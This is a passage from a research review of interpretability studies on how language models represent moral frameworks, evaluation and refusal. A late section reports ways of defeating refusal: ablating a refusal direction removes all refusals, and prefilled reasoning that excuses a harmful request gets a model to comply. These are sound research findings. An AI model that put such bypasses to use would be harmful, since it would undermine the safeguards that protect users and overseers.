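| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Llama and Yi moved as intended in both directions, but Vicuna did not. Blocking Vicuna's deontology branch made it 20 points less likely to name utilitarianism. This is a shift in the wrong direction, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as a milder response at the utilitarian end.

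One possible explanation is that disturbing Vicuna in almost any way makes it name deontology more often. Xu and Sun saw a similar drift in three other models, where adding a random vector lowered utilitarian reasoning more than Kantian reasoning. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this, but Yuan and colleagues report no such control. A drift toward deontology can't explain the rises in Llama and Yi.

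### From a switch to a dial

Blocking a branch works like a switch, and Yuan and colleagues wanted a dial. They ran each model with one branch blocked, then with the other, on up to 14,167 further conflicts from the forum, and recorded the hidden states at each branch point. They then used a technique from the analysis of brain waves to look for a direction w that maximises

(variance along w with deontology blocked) / (variance along w with utilitarianism blocked)

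The direction with the largest ratio became the utilitarian direction u, and the one with the smallest became the deontological direction d. The method first subtracts each group's average, so u and d are directions along which one group varies more than the other, not ones along which it scores higher.

To set the dial, a user chooses a weight for each framework, such as 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological. While the model writes, the method makes the smallest change to each hidden state h that satisfies

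k × (d · h − u · h) = log(deontological weight / utilitarian weight)

where k is a fixed scale, which was 1 in these experiments. Equal weights require a difference of zero. Weights of 80% and 20% require log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so if the current difference is 0.50, the method shifts it by −1.89.

With this method, Llama's average U stayed within five points of the requested weight at all 11 settings from 0% to 100%. The average error was about 2 points for Llama, 5 for Vicuna and 9 for Yi. Vicuna needed an extra step because the method otherwise could not distinguish requests above 50% from those below 50%. Stating the weights in the prompt worked much less well. When the prompt asked Llama for 40% utilitarianism, U was about 10%. Scores on arithmetic, trivia and translation mostly stayed steady, but Vicuna's and Yi's dropped noticeably when the utilitarian weight was close to zero.

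### Control of the reasoning or of a word

The method selects neurons by their response to a word, then mainly measures how likely the model is to choose that word. It could therefore succeed by changing the probability of the word "deontology" without otherwise affecting how the model reasons. This circularity is a serious problem for a claim about moral reasoning, though it is only partial, because the method selects neurons by what activates them and not by what they add to the output.

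In one of several checks by Yuan and colleagues, people read 100 sentences each from Llama and Vicuna and judged whether the justification matched the framework named at the start. They found a match in 81% of Llama's sentences and 85% of Vicuna's, so someone who uses the method will mostly get reasons of the kind requested.

The match between the label and the justification does not show that the edit changed anything except the label. Once a model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", those words are part of its input, and any competent model will go on to discuss outcomes. A better test would apply the edit only after the model had written a neutral opening, then ask readers to identify the framework.

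A second check avoids the framework names. The prompt asked Llama to choose between two general principles by answering A for never violating individual rights or duties, or B for maximising overall welfare. Over 495 random draws, the share of B answers closely matched the requested utilitarian weight, at 73% for a weight of 70% and 23% for a weight of 30%. This is the best evidence that the method controls more than the two framework names. However, every draw used the same question, with A as the deontological option, so a bias toward one letter would give the same result. Repeating the test with the letters swapped would rule that out.

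The method also worked on Llama with a different collection of everyday dilemmas. Blocking one branch raised U from 43% to 68%, and blocking the other lowered it to 6%. The method also worked for utilitarianism against justice, though it was weaker in the direction of justice, lowering U only from 62% to 38%. These results show that the effect does not depend on the Reddit forum or on the word "deontology", although they still rely on the same kind of measure.

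### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun compared each steering vector with one built the same way for a rival framework, and scored the reasoning itself for both frameworks. A random vector would be a weaker control because it would not make the model more inclined to discuss ethics in general, as any framework's vector might.

Researchers built steering vectors for Kantian deontology and for act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces, in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each of 64 moral situations, they recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token, at layer 20 of 32, under two instructions. One was a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and the other also defined a framework and asked the model to apply it. Each framework's vector was the average difference between the two hidden states. Two other standard methods gave nearly the same directions.

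They then added each vector while the model answered new situations in its own words. Another language model gave every answer a Kantian score and a utilitarian score, each between 0 and 1, based on whether the answer used that framework's standard, applied it to the situation, and drew its conclusion from it. Both scores could rise together, which Yuan's U does not allow.

Xu and Sun define two quantities. The selectivity of an intervention q is how much more it changes the score for its target t than the score for the rival r:

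Sel(q) = [Y_t(q) − Y_t(0)] − [Y_r(q) − Y_r(0)]

where Y_t(q) is the target's score under the intervention and Y_t(0) is its score without one. Specificity compares the two vectors on the target's score:

Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_r)

Suppose an unsteered answer scores 0.50 for each framework. The Kantian vector changes the scores to 0.70 Kantian and 0.68 utilitarian, and the utilitarian vector changes them to 0.69 Kantian and 0.70 utilitarian. Each vector raises its own framework's score by 0.20, but the two vectors have almost the same effect. The Kantian specificity is only 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, and the utilitarian specificity is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02.

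The test averages the two specificities, which always gives the same result as averaging the two vectors' selectivities. Averaging keeps a difference in the vectors' strength from being mistaken for a difference in their content. For example, if the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.20 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.10, the specificities would be +0.10 and −0.10, and their average would be zero.

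*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses vectors for simple tasks to show how much the choice of comparison can matter. In a Qwen model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector, but three other structured vectors of the same length had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. In a Llama model, only the intended vector had a large effect.

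### Two vectors with the same effect

Before seeing the results, Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12 (0.083), which is half a point on the six-point scale behind each score. The main experiment tested three recipes at two strengths in three models, and specificity was reliably below 1/12 in all 18 cases.

That experiment used only eight new situations. For each model, Xu and Sun repeated only the main recipe at the greater strength on 24 more. The table gives the results for all 32.

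| Model | Selectivity of naming the framework in the prompt | Average specificity of the vectors | Upper bound (95%) | Identical answers under the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The models can reason within either framework when prompted. In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and could follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both frameworks. Asking for Kantian reasoning in the prompt changed the scores to 1.00 Kantian and 0 utilitarian, while adding either steering vector left both at 0.83.

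The last column of the table does not depend on scoring, since identical answers must get the same score. However, the steering strengths in the main experiment were low. The highest were between a sixth and a half of the shift that the instruction produces. Some vectors may have looked interchangeable because they had very little effect, especially in Qwen, where many of the identical answers also matched the unsteered answer.

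The scoring has weaknesses too. A second language model put every case it checked in the same category as the first, but the two evaluators agreed only weakly on the Kantian score, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34. A small change in Kantian reasoning could therefore go unnoticed. The large effects of prompting show that the scores can at least detect a big change.

### The shared and specific parts

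Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part on which they differ. Xu and Sun write the Kantian and utilitarian vectors as

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the shared part and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the specific part. (This d is unrelated to Yuan's deontological direction.) If the two vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, then the specific part's share of their squared length is (1 − c)/2. The cosine was about 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so the specific part made up only 5% to 8%.

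To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun recorded the hidden states under other instructions. The shared part was similar to the shift produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and less similar to the shift produced by adding an irrelevant paragraph. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. Requests for an economic or a legal perspective shared a component that pointed in much the same direction (cosine about 0.7), so the shared part isn't specific to ethics. Most of each of the two framework vectors therefore represents a request to answer from a particular perspective.

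*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that the directions for six moral systems can similarly substitute for one another in 13 models. Steering changed how strongly the models endorsed an act about as much as it changed which framework they emphasised. The study describes the common component as endorsement, while Xu and Sun describe the one they found as a request, so what the frameworks share is not settled.

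The problem also arises outside moral philosophy. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, built vectors for 21 workplace values, such as privacy and innovation, by comparing answers that upheld all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated them. The vectors were almost identical, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94. Comparing answers to prompts that differed by a single value reduced the overlap to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute value. But when Mittal and colleagues steered toward one value, the target value's score still changed less than the other values' scores did on average, and in two of the three models it fell. Reducing the overlap between vectors therefore does not guarantee separate control, so steering along Shi's two nearly uncorrelated directions may not provide it either.

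### Stronger steering and other sites

To fix this, Xu and Sun discarded the shared part and steered along the specific part alone. At the direction's natural strength, meaning the size of the difference that the two instructions produce, this recovered about a tenth of the selectivity that prompting achieves. A random vector as long as the full framework vectors did just as well, because of the drift away from utilitarian reasoning. At greater strengths, the specific direction recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity before the answers became too incoherent or inaccurate, while a comparable random direction recovered at most an eighth. The models therefore have a direction that distinguishes the two frameworks, but its effect is modest.

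A few other combinations reached the 1/12 margin. One was in Llama at layer 26, but it did not appear at the neighbouring layers. The others were in OLMo, using vectors from instructions that only named the framework, vectors at twice their natural strength, and vectors at three layers at once. In the first two of these OLMo settings, the margin was reached because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it further. The vectors are therefore not quite interchangeable in every setting, but none of these differences comes close to the effect of a prompt.

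To check that a vector could pass the test, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. These had much less in common than the framework vectors, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, so the part specific to each tone made up roughly 25% to 40% of the squared length. At twice its natural strength, each vector moved answers toward its own tone. The pair exceeded the margin in all three models and recovered a quarter to four tenths of the effect of prompting for a tone. At the same multiple, the framework vectors recovered at most about a sixth of the effect of prompting for a framework. A general failure of steering at layer 20 therefore does not explain why the framework vectors failed the test.

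A further experiment by Xu and Sun helps explain the gap between steering and prompting. They ran a neutral prompt but replaced the last token's hidden state at every layer with its state under a framework instruction. This gave the model the same next-word probabilities as the instruction itself. Yet the full answer recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often led to the same answer. When a prompt contains an instruction, attention heads can attend to it as the model generates each later token, but the neutral prompt had no instruction. The choice of framework seems to depend on information spread over many tokens, which a vector from the last token largely misses.

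### Which result bears on separate pathways

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether steering can select a framework, but their methods and measures differed. Yuan and colleagues edited 17 to 25 layers in older models and measured which framework the model named. Xu and Sun mostly added one vector at one layer in newer models and measured the reasoning in the model's free answers. They did not try Yuan's blocking or calibration, so they have not shown that Yuan's method fails.

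The difference in measures probably explains much of the disagreement. As a baseline, Yuan and colleagues took directions from prompts that named each framework and applied them at a single layer. In Llama-2, this kept U within about 10 points of the requested weight on average. Xu and Sun also took their direction between the frameworks from prompts and applied it at a single layer, but it recovered only a tenth of prompting's effect on reasoning. The baseline used layer 27 of 32, where an edit can affect the next word almost directly. Changing which name follows "From a" seems far easier than changing the reasons throughout an answer, although the models and the strength of the edits also differed.

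Yuan's results can't show that the two frameworks have separate pathways, although blocking each branch seems to cause opposite losses, as two kinds of brain damage might. The problem is that U measures only the share of the two names' combined probability that goes to "utilitarianism". Suppose both names start at 0.30, so U is 50%. If blocking the deontology branch lowers "deontology" to 0.10 and leaves "utilitarianism" unchanged, U rises to 75%. U also rises to 75% if blocking that branch lowers "deontology" to 0.05 and "utilitarianism" to 0.15. Only the first case is a selective loss. Researchers could distinguish the two by scoring the edited models' free answers for both frameworks, and by blocking neurons selected with unrelated words.

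Xu and Sun's result is more informative about separate pathways, because their scores could have shown one framework changing without the other. It is good evidence that a vector built from a "Kantian" instruction does not isolate a Kantian process. Their replacement experiment suggests that some of the relevant information lies outside the place where they built their vectors, so the result is much weaker evidence that no such process exists. They also studied how models respond when asked to use a framework, and a model might reach its ordinary moral judgments differently.

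Neither study compared instant answers with answers given after written reasoning, so they don't bear on intuitive and deliberative processing. They also didn't measure whether steering changed the verdict. Yuan's prompt required the model to state its verdict before naming a framework, so the framework served to justify a decision the model had already stated. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, a study of more than 600 trolley problems, found that reasoning written before an answer favoured deontological principles, while explanations written afterwards shifted toward consequences. The unedited models' preference for naming utilitarianism, between 58% and 81%, may therefore come partly from asking for the verdict first.

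## Removing components to see what a moral verdict needs

Researchers also remove or replace parts of the model, because steering does not show what a verdict normally depends on. Liga and colleagues did this in 14 models and, in every one, found attention heads that affect moral verdicts. The same heads affect verdicts on prudence, manners, taste and evidence about as much.

### Three explanations for a "moral" head

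The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral issue, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of these. To tell them apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens, where one phrase is better than the other by a particular standard.

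| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |

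Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended standard. The team kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed: 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms, and 40 descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after rain or after drought, in which nobody's conduct is at issue. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

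Every phrase appeared once with the ending "is morally" and once with just "is". Two example sentences came first, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tyre bad, so that the model would continue with praise or criticism even without the word "morally". The seven models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

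### Copying and removing heads

The team scored each verdict by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. In an invented example, a model scores 0.50 for comforting the child and −0.30 for mocking them. The gap of 0.80 measures how much more favorably the model rates comforting.

To patch a head, the team ran the "mocking" prompt but copied in that head's output from the "comforting" prompt. If the score rises from −0.30 to −0.26, the head has an effect of 0.04. They did this for every head and divided each effect by the total for that pair of prompts. If the total is 0.40, this head's share is 10%.

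The team removed attention heads by replacing each head's output with an average, then measured the gap again. If the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.60, the model has lost a quarter of its preference for comforting over mocking.

For each model, they tested the ten heads that had looked most specific to morality in an earlier search on 73 other moral pairs. If those heads are specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on the new moral pairs than on the pairs about other norms.

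### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

The heads were no more important for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads were slightly less important for moral pairs. They were not just detecting the word "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

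Removing the heads gave the same result. The table shows how much of their preference for the better version the models lost. The measure of preference differs between some rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Prompt | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Ends in "is", after the two example sentences | 18% | 21% |
| Ends in "is", with no example sentences | 24% | 22% |
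| Asks whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| Ends in "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| Asks for a choice between Option A and Option B | 24% | 21% |

The evidence is weakest when models choose between two options. Removing the ten heads did more damage than removing every random set of ten in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in seven on the other pairs. The conclusion is therefore best supported for verdicts that a model expresses in words such as "good" and "wrong".

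The heads also matter for text that the team did not write. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable acts ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and unacceptable ones ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms") by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

Even "judgment of conduct" may be too narrow a description of what the heads do. They had about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but all the descriptive pairs were about things. Liga and colleagues therefore added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads mattered as much for these pairs as for judgments of conduct. With it, the heads' effect on the new pairs was about halfway between their effects on descriptive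 pairs and on pairs about norms. The heads seem to help with evaluation in general, including of outcomes that nobody chose.

This is strong evidence against a set of heads used only for moral judgment, at least among the heads that matter most, but much weaker evidence that moral judgment is a single process. The ten heads account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the preference on the main prompts, and the rest could depend on components that process rules and outcomes differently.

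The pairs could not have revealed such a difference anyway. Comforting a child is better than mocking one by any moral rule, and it has better results. Four of the five annotators had to agree on the better version, which excludes most real dilemmas. The benchmark sentence about smothering a baby resembles the crying baby dilemma, but in it nobody's life depends on the baby's silence. In process dissociation terms, these items are closer to congruent dilemmas than to incongruent ones, so a loss of aversion to harm and a loss of concern for outcomes would look alike.

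### What is specific to moral judgment

The models do encode which standard applies. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", their answer matched the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads, with a typical accuracy of 83%. It did equally well with ten randomly chosen heads, so this information is widespread in the model.

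To test whether the verdict depends on the label "moral", Liga and colleagues identified the direction in the hidden state that makes a model more likely to later use words such as "morality" and "ethics". In seven of the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, removing this direction caused the drop of 2% to 11% mentioned earlier. The preference on pairs about other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. The label therefore influences the verdict, but only slightly.

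Pairs that contrast morality with prudence usually differ in topic as well as in the standard that applies. To control for topic, the team wrote 23 sets of "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The danger is the same, but only the first is a moral matter. The models gave more probability to moral words for the moral twin in 84% of cases. They also judged it more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. The models distinguish harm to others from harm to oneself, but the components the team identified hardly explain how.

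### How a component can look more moral than it is

Without the controls, the study would have supported the opposite conclusion. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the original moral pairs than on neutral ones, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When the team compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that used the same wording and answer words, this ratio fell to 1.03. Something about the neutral prompts had inflated the effects mentioned earlier.

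A difference in wording also confounded a search for moral features. Liga and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. They found many features that were active for moral prompts and inactive for neutral ones, but these features mostly detected the last word of the prompt. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and most of the neutral ones in "typically". When the team swapped these words in one model, the features' average activity rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts.

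Choosing and testing components on the same examples inflated the results too. In one early analysis of features, specificity ratios of 17.85 and 19.56 fell to 1.92 and 1.49 once the team corrected for this. For the heads, the team ran the test in both directions. Heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. For heads chosen on pairs about other norms, the ratio in the opposite direction was nearly the same, at 1.01. Even if prompts are divided into two groups at random, some heads will have a larger share on one group by chance, so a larger share on moral prompts is weak evidence of moral specificity unless it exceeds this baseline.

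### One axis for "good" and "true"

A different kind of experiment suggests that evaluation is shared even more widely. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked models to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. In a middle layer of their main model, Qwen2.5-14B, a statement's position along this direction predicted the model's answer (correlation 0.89).

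Steering along the axis also changed how the model rated the tone of news headlines. It shifted the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" in either direction, but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". The axis also tracked whether the model accepted simple facts, such as that "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet. Lu and colleagues call it the Valence-Assent Axis because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees with it. They found such an axis in all eight models they tested.

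Scores on this axis correlated at 0.995 with scores on an axis built from the alphabet questions, which makes the two sound nearly identical. They need not be. Suppose the hidden states for true and false statements have a standard deviation of 10 along the truth axis and only 0.5 in another direction. An axis at 60 degrees to the truth axis gives the score

0.5 × truth score + 0.87 × other score

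and this still correlates with the truth score at more than 0.99, because the truth score varies so much more. The steering results are better evidence of a shared representation, since the axis came from opinions and changed other kinds of judgment too.

When Lu and colleagues steered a model toward a wrong answer and asked it to think first, it often wrote reasoning to support that answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, for example, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". A general push toward agreement or disagreement can therefore corrupt the steps of an argument. Steering influenced the reasoning as well as the answer, so the result does not show that an unsteered model settles its verdict first and then justifies it.

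A shared axis for verdicts is compatible with two processes. Shenhav and Greene proposed that one brain region combines emotional and practical considerations before a person answers, and an axis could do the same in a model. Lu and colleagues suggest that a rapid process that sets the stance interacts with a more deliberate one that retrieves knowledge. They added activity along the axis but did not report removing it, and they tested no sacrificial dilemmas.

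### Distinct directions that do the same work

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, the workshop study of 13 models described earlier, offers a structural explanation for why directions for different moral systems can replace one another. All the directions lie in one small subspace (a set of directions in the hidden state) for endorsement. Each system still has its own direction, so the models do not reduce ethics to a single axis of approval.

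How well the substitution works depends on the target framework, so some specialisation is possible. However, Xu and Sun found that at every layer, the part shared by their framework vectors was at least six times as large as the part specific to each framework.

The shared subspace is already present in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reshapes it. Later training on preferences between answers changes it much less. Training models to give agreeable moral advice therefore probably did not create this shared evaluation.

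### Moral neurons and moral foundations

Earlier ablation results seemed to support the idea that models have specialised moral components. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, compared neurons' activity on pairs of opposed statements, such as one saying that people should always help a stranger in distress and another saying that ignoring a stranger's suffering is acceptable. They called a neuron "moral" if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs and the difference in activity exceeded a small threshold. They then set groups of these neurons to zero. Without the neurons for care, some models gave less empathetic and more apathetic replies.

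This shows that the neurons affect what the models write, but not that they are specific to morality. The 55% criterion is lenient. With 20 pairs, a neuron with no preference would meet it about four times in ten, although the activity threshold would exclude some of those. The controls were neutral statements, not judgments by other norms. Removing neurons for sanctity sometimes also made the text less cohesive, because some of those neurons responded to punctuation or sentence structure. A reply can also become less empathetic without its verdict changing.

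Liga and colleagues ran a stricter version. They used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons per layer that best distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms. On the other half, they replaced those neurons' activity with its average. In four Llama models, without the word "morally", the preference on moral pairs fell by 5% to 9%, while the other preferences changed by no more than 3%. But on the twins, removing the neurons weakened the judgment about one's own seatbelt roughly as much as the one about the child's. The neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation more than to the moral standard.

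The evidence for distinct directions is better. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built vectors for five of the six moral foundations (all except liberty) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They included breaches of social convention as a control that most studies of this kind lack. They tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models, all 35 vectors separated the posts better than chance, though the weakest was only slightly better.

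Steering worked in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. As the team strengthened a vector, the model's agreement with questionnaire items about that foundation rose roughly in proportion. This result does not show whether scores for the other foundations stay the same, which a competing-target test would measure. The vectors also affected the models' stated political ideology and general values.

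The directions for six moral foundations are clearly different but likely share a component. Reblitz-Richardson found that their average cosine was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions built the same way for non-moral concepts.

### Refusing and judging

The clearest separation so far is between judging an act and refusing a request. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked both across published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text. Their cosine similarity to the directions in the final pretrained model rose from 0.87 after 1,000 steps to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them almost unchanged.

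The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so training as an assistant largely created it. Reblitz-Richardson describes the result as broad moral comprehension alongside a narrow mechanism for refusal. "Comprehension" is a strong word for this, because a probe could already separate moral from neutral text perfectly at the earliest checkpoint, which suggests the task is easy.

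Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly affected its moral judgments (0.73 compared with 0.75), which is a single dissociation.

Reblitz-Richardson also used patching to find out what each decision depends on, with 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. The patching copied activity from one request in each pair to the other, first along one direction related to morality and then along more. The table shows how much of the full patch's effect each partial patch reproduced.

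| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

As the patch widened, its effect on judgment kept growing, while its effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single direction for harm had a similar effect on refusal (33%). In OLMo, refusal therefore seems to depend mainly on a signal of harm, while judgment also depends on other moral information.

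The evidence for this contrast is not yet firm. The patching experiment measured movement along the judgment and refusal directions, not actual replies, partly because OLMo rarely refuses. Reblitz-Richardson computed only one interval for a difference between judgment and refusal, and it includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39).

Llama-3.1-8B also behaves differently, with moral directions reproducing 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Removing its refusal direction lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while random removals left it at about 75%. Results for Qwen were inconclusive. The separation between refusing and judging may therefore depend on a model's training.

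### Does refusal work like an alarm?

A model whose refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm, while it also makes a wider evaluation, resembles Greene's account of an automatic alarm working alongside slower reasoning. The ablation in OLMo is also similar to the vmPFC damage in the patients who still knew the usual moral rules.

The most important difference between Greene's alarm and OLMo's refusal direction is their effect on moral judgment. vmPFC patients reach different verdicts without the alarm, but removing the refusal direction hardly changed OLMo's judgments. OLMo's refusal mechanism affects whether the model helps with a request, which is closer to a decision about how to act than to an opinion about what is right. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also found that OLMo sometimes chooses an action it has judged to be wrong. Removing refusal did affect Llama's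 moral judgments, but refusal in Llama depends on broad moral content rather than a narrow alarm signal.

The refusal and judgment directions also come from the same token, before the model has written an answer, so the wider evaluation is no more deliberative than the refusal. Written reasoning can affect whether a model refuses if the model was trained to use it. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an analysis that made a harmless request look harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. When the analysis excused a harmful request, the model complied in six of ten cases. These small samples suggest that deliberation can override a refusal, but the researcher supplied the start of the reasoning.

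One could test the alarm idea directly by removing the refusal direction and then giving the model sacrificial dilemmas. If the direction works like the emotional response that patients with vmPFC damage lack, the model should accept more harms that save several people and still reject selfish ones. If the direction only controls compliance, the verdicts should stay the same.

### The missing ablation

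No published study up to early December 2026 appears to have removed components from a language model and selectively changed its utilitarian or deontological answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues came closest by blocking neurons, but they measured which framework a model named when explaining a verdict on an everyday conflict. Shi removed the directions for framing and for the correct answer and found almost no selective change. Dasdan and colleagues used many versions of the trolley problem but did not intervene on the model.

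A good first test would be to remove the ten heads in each of Liga and colleagues' models while the model answers congruent and incongruent dilemmas, then calculate the utilitarian tendency U and the deontological tendency D. The hypothetical intact model described earlier had U = 0.30 and D = 0.86, which a single score with a weight on outcomes of 0.90 and a reluctance to harm of 1.30 could also produce. If the heads contribute equally to both influences, removing them might shrink the weight and the reluctance by a quarter, to 0.675 and 0.975. The model would then reject 84% of congruent harms and 57% of incongruent ones, which would lower both tendencies a little, to U = 0.26 and D = 0.78.

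If instead one fell sharply and the other did not change, the heads would be doing something more specific than general evaluation. Researchers would then need to find a second set of heads with the opposite effect. They should choose heads by their effect on dilemmas in which only the number of lives changes, and separately on dilemmas in which only the kind of harm changes. The original pairs used to find the ten heads mixed such cases. In one pair, the lie stays the same but its purpose changes from saving innocent lives to saving face.

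That experiment would still concern the content of the verdict. Liga and colleagues read each verdict from the model's next word, and they gave all the models, including the instruction-tuned ones, plain text to complete rather than a question in a conversation. It is unknown whether the same heads matter after a model has written several paragraphs of reasoning.

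## Whether emotion signals drive moral verdicts in language models

Patients with vmPFC damage are more likely to approve of sacrificing someone to save several people, apparently because they lack the usual emotional response to causing harm. If an emotion-like signal leads a language model to reject personal harm, weakening that signal should make the model more likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. It should not change the model's verdict on the switch case, its rejection of selfish harms or its general ability.

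An emotion signal here is internal activity that tracks an emotion concept, such as fear, and affects what the model writes. A model could have such signals without feeling anything, and the experiments on them do not test whether it has feelings. Several studies have used an easier method, which is to change the emotion in the prompt.

### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, started with 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion from a list of 12 and wrote a new version with each. For example, one version reads "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and the other replaces relief with sadness. Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).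 The table shows the average change in rating from the original.

| Model | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative ones lower it, but only four of the seven models show both effects. They also claim that smaller models shift more, which fits the results for positive emotions better than those for negative ones. In the Llama family, positive emotions shifted the larger model about half as much as the smaller one, while negative emotions shifted both by nearly the same amount.

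The team also used claims about what people deserve, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because the speaker cheated on him (unreasonable). Adding the same emotion to both kinds of claim sometimes reversed the verdicts, so that unreasonable claims scored higher than reasonable ones. This happened in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions, but in 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. The study did not add neutral phrases for comparison, so rewording alone may explain some reversals.

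Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their ratings rose slightly with both positive emotions (+0.20) and negative ones (+0.25), which Saim and Jiang take as evidence that people lack the models' bias. Four people are too few to show this, especially as the average change with negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85 across the four. Each person also rated all three versions of each situation, so they could have noticed the added emotion and discounted it.

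A bigger problem is that the emotion belongs to the narrator, whereas Greene's account concerns the emotional response of the person making the judgment. The exceptions in the data suggest that models use the emotion as information about the narrator. Remorse raised acceptability, perhaps because it implies that the narrator recognises a wrong, while relief could lower it.

### Bad smells and pleasant picnics

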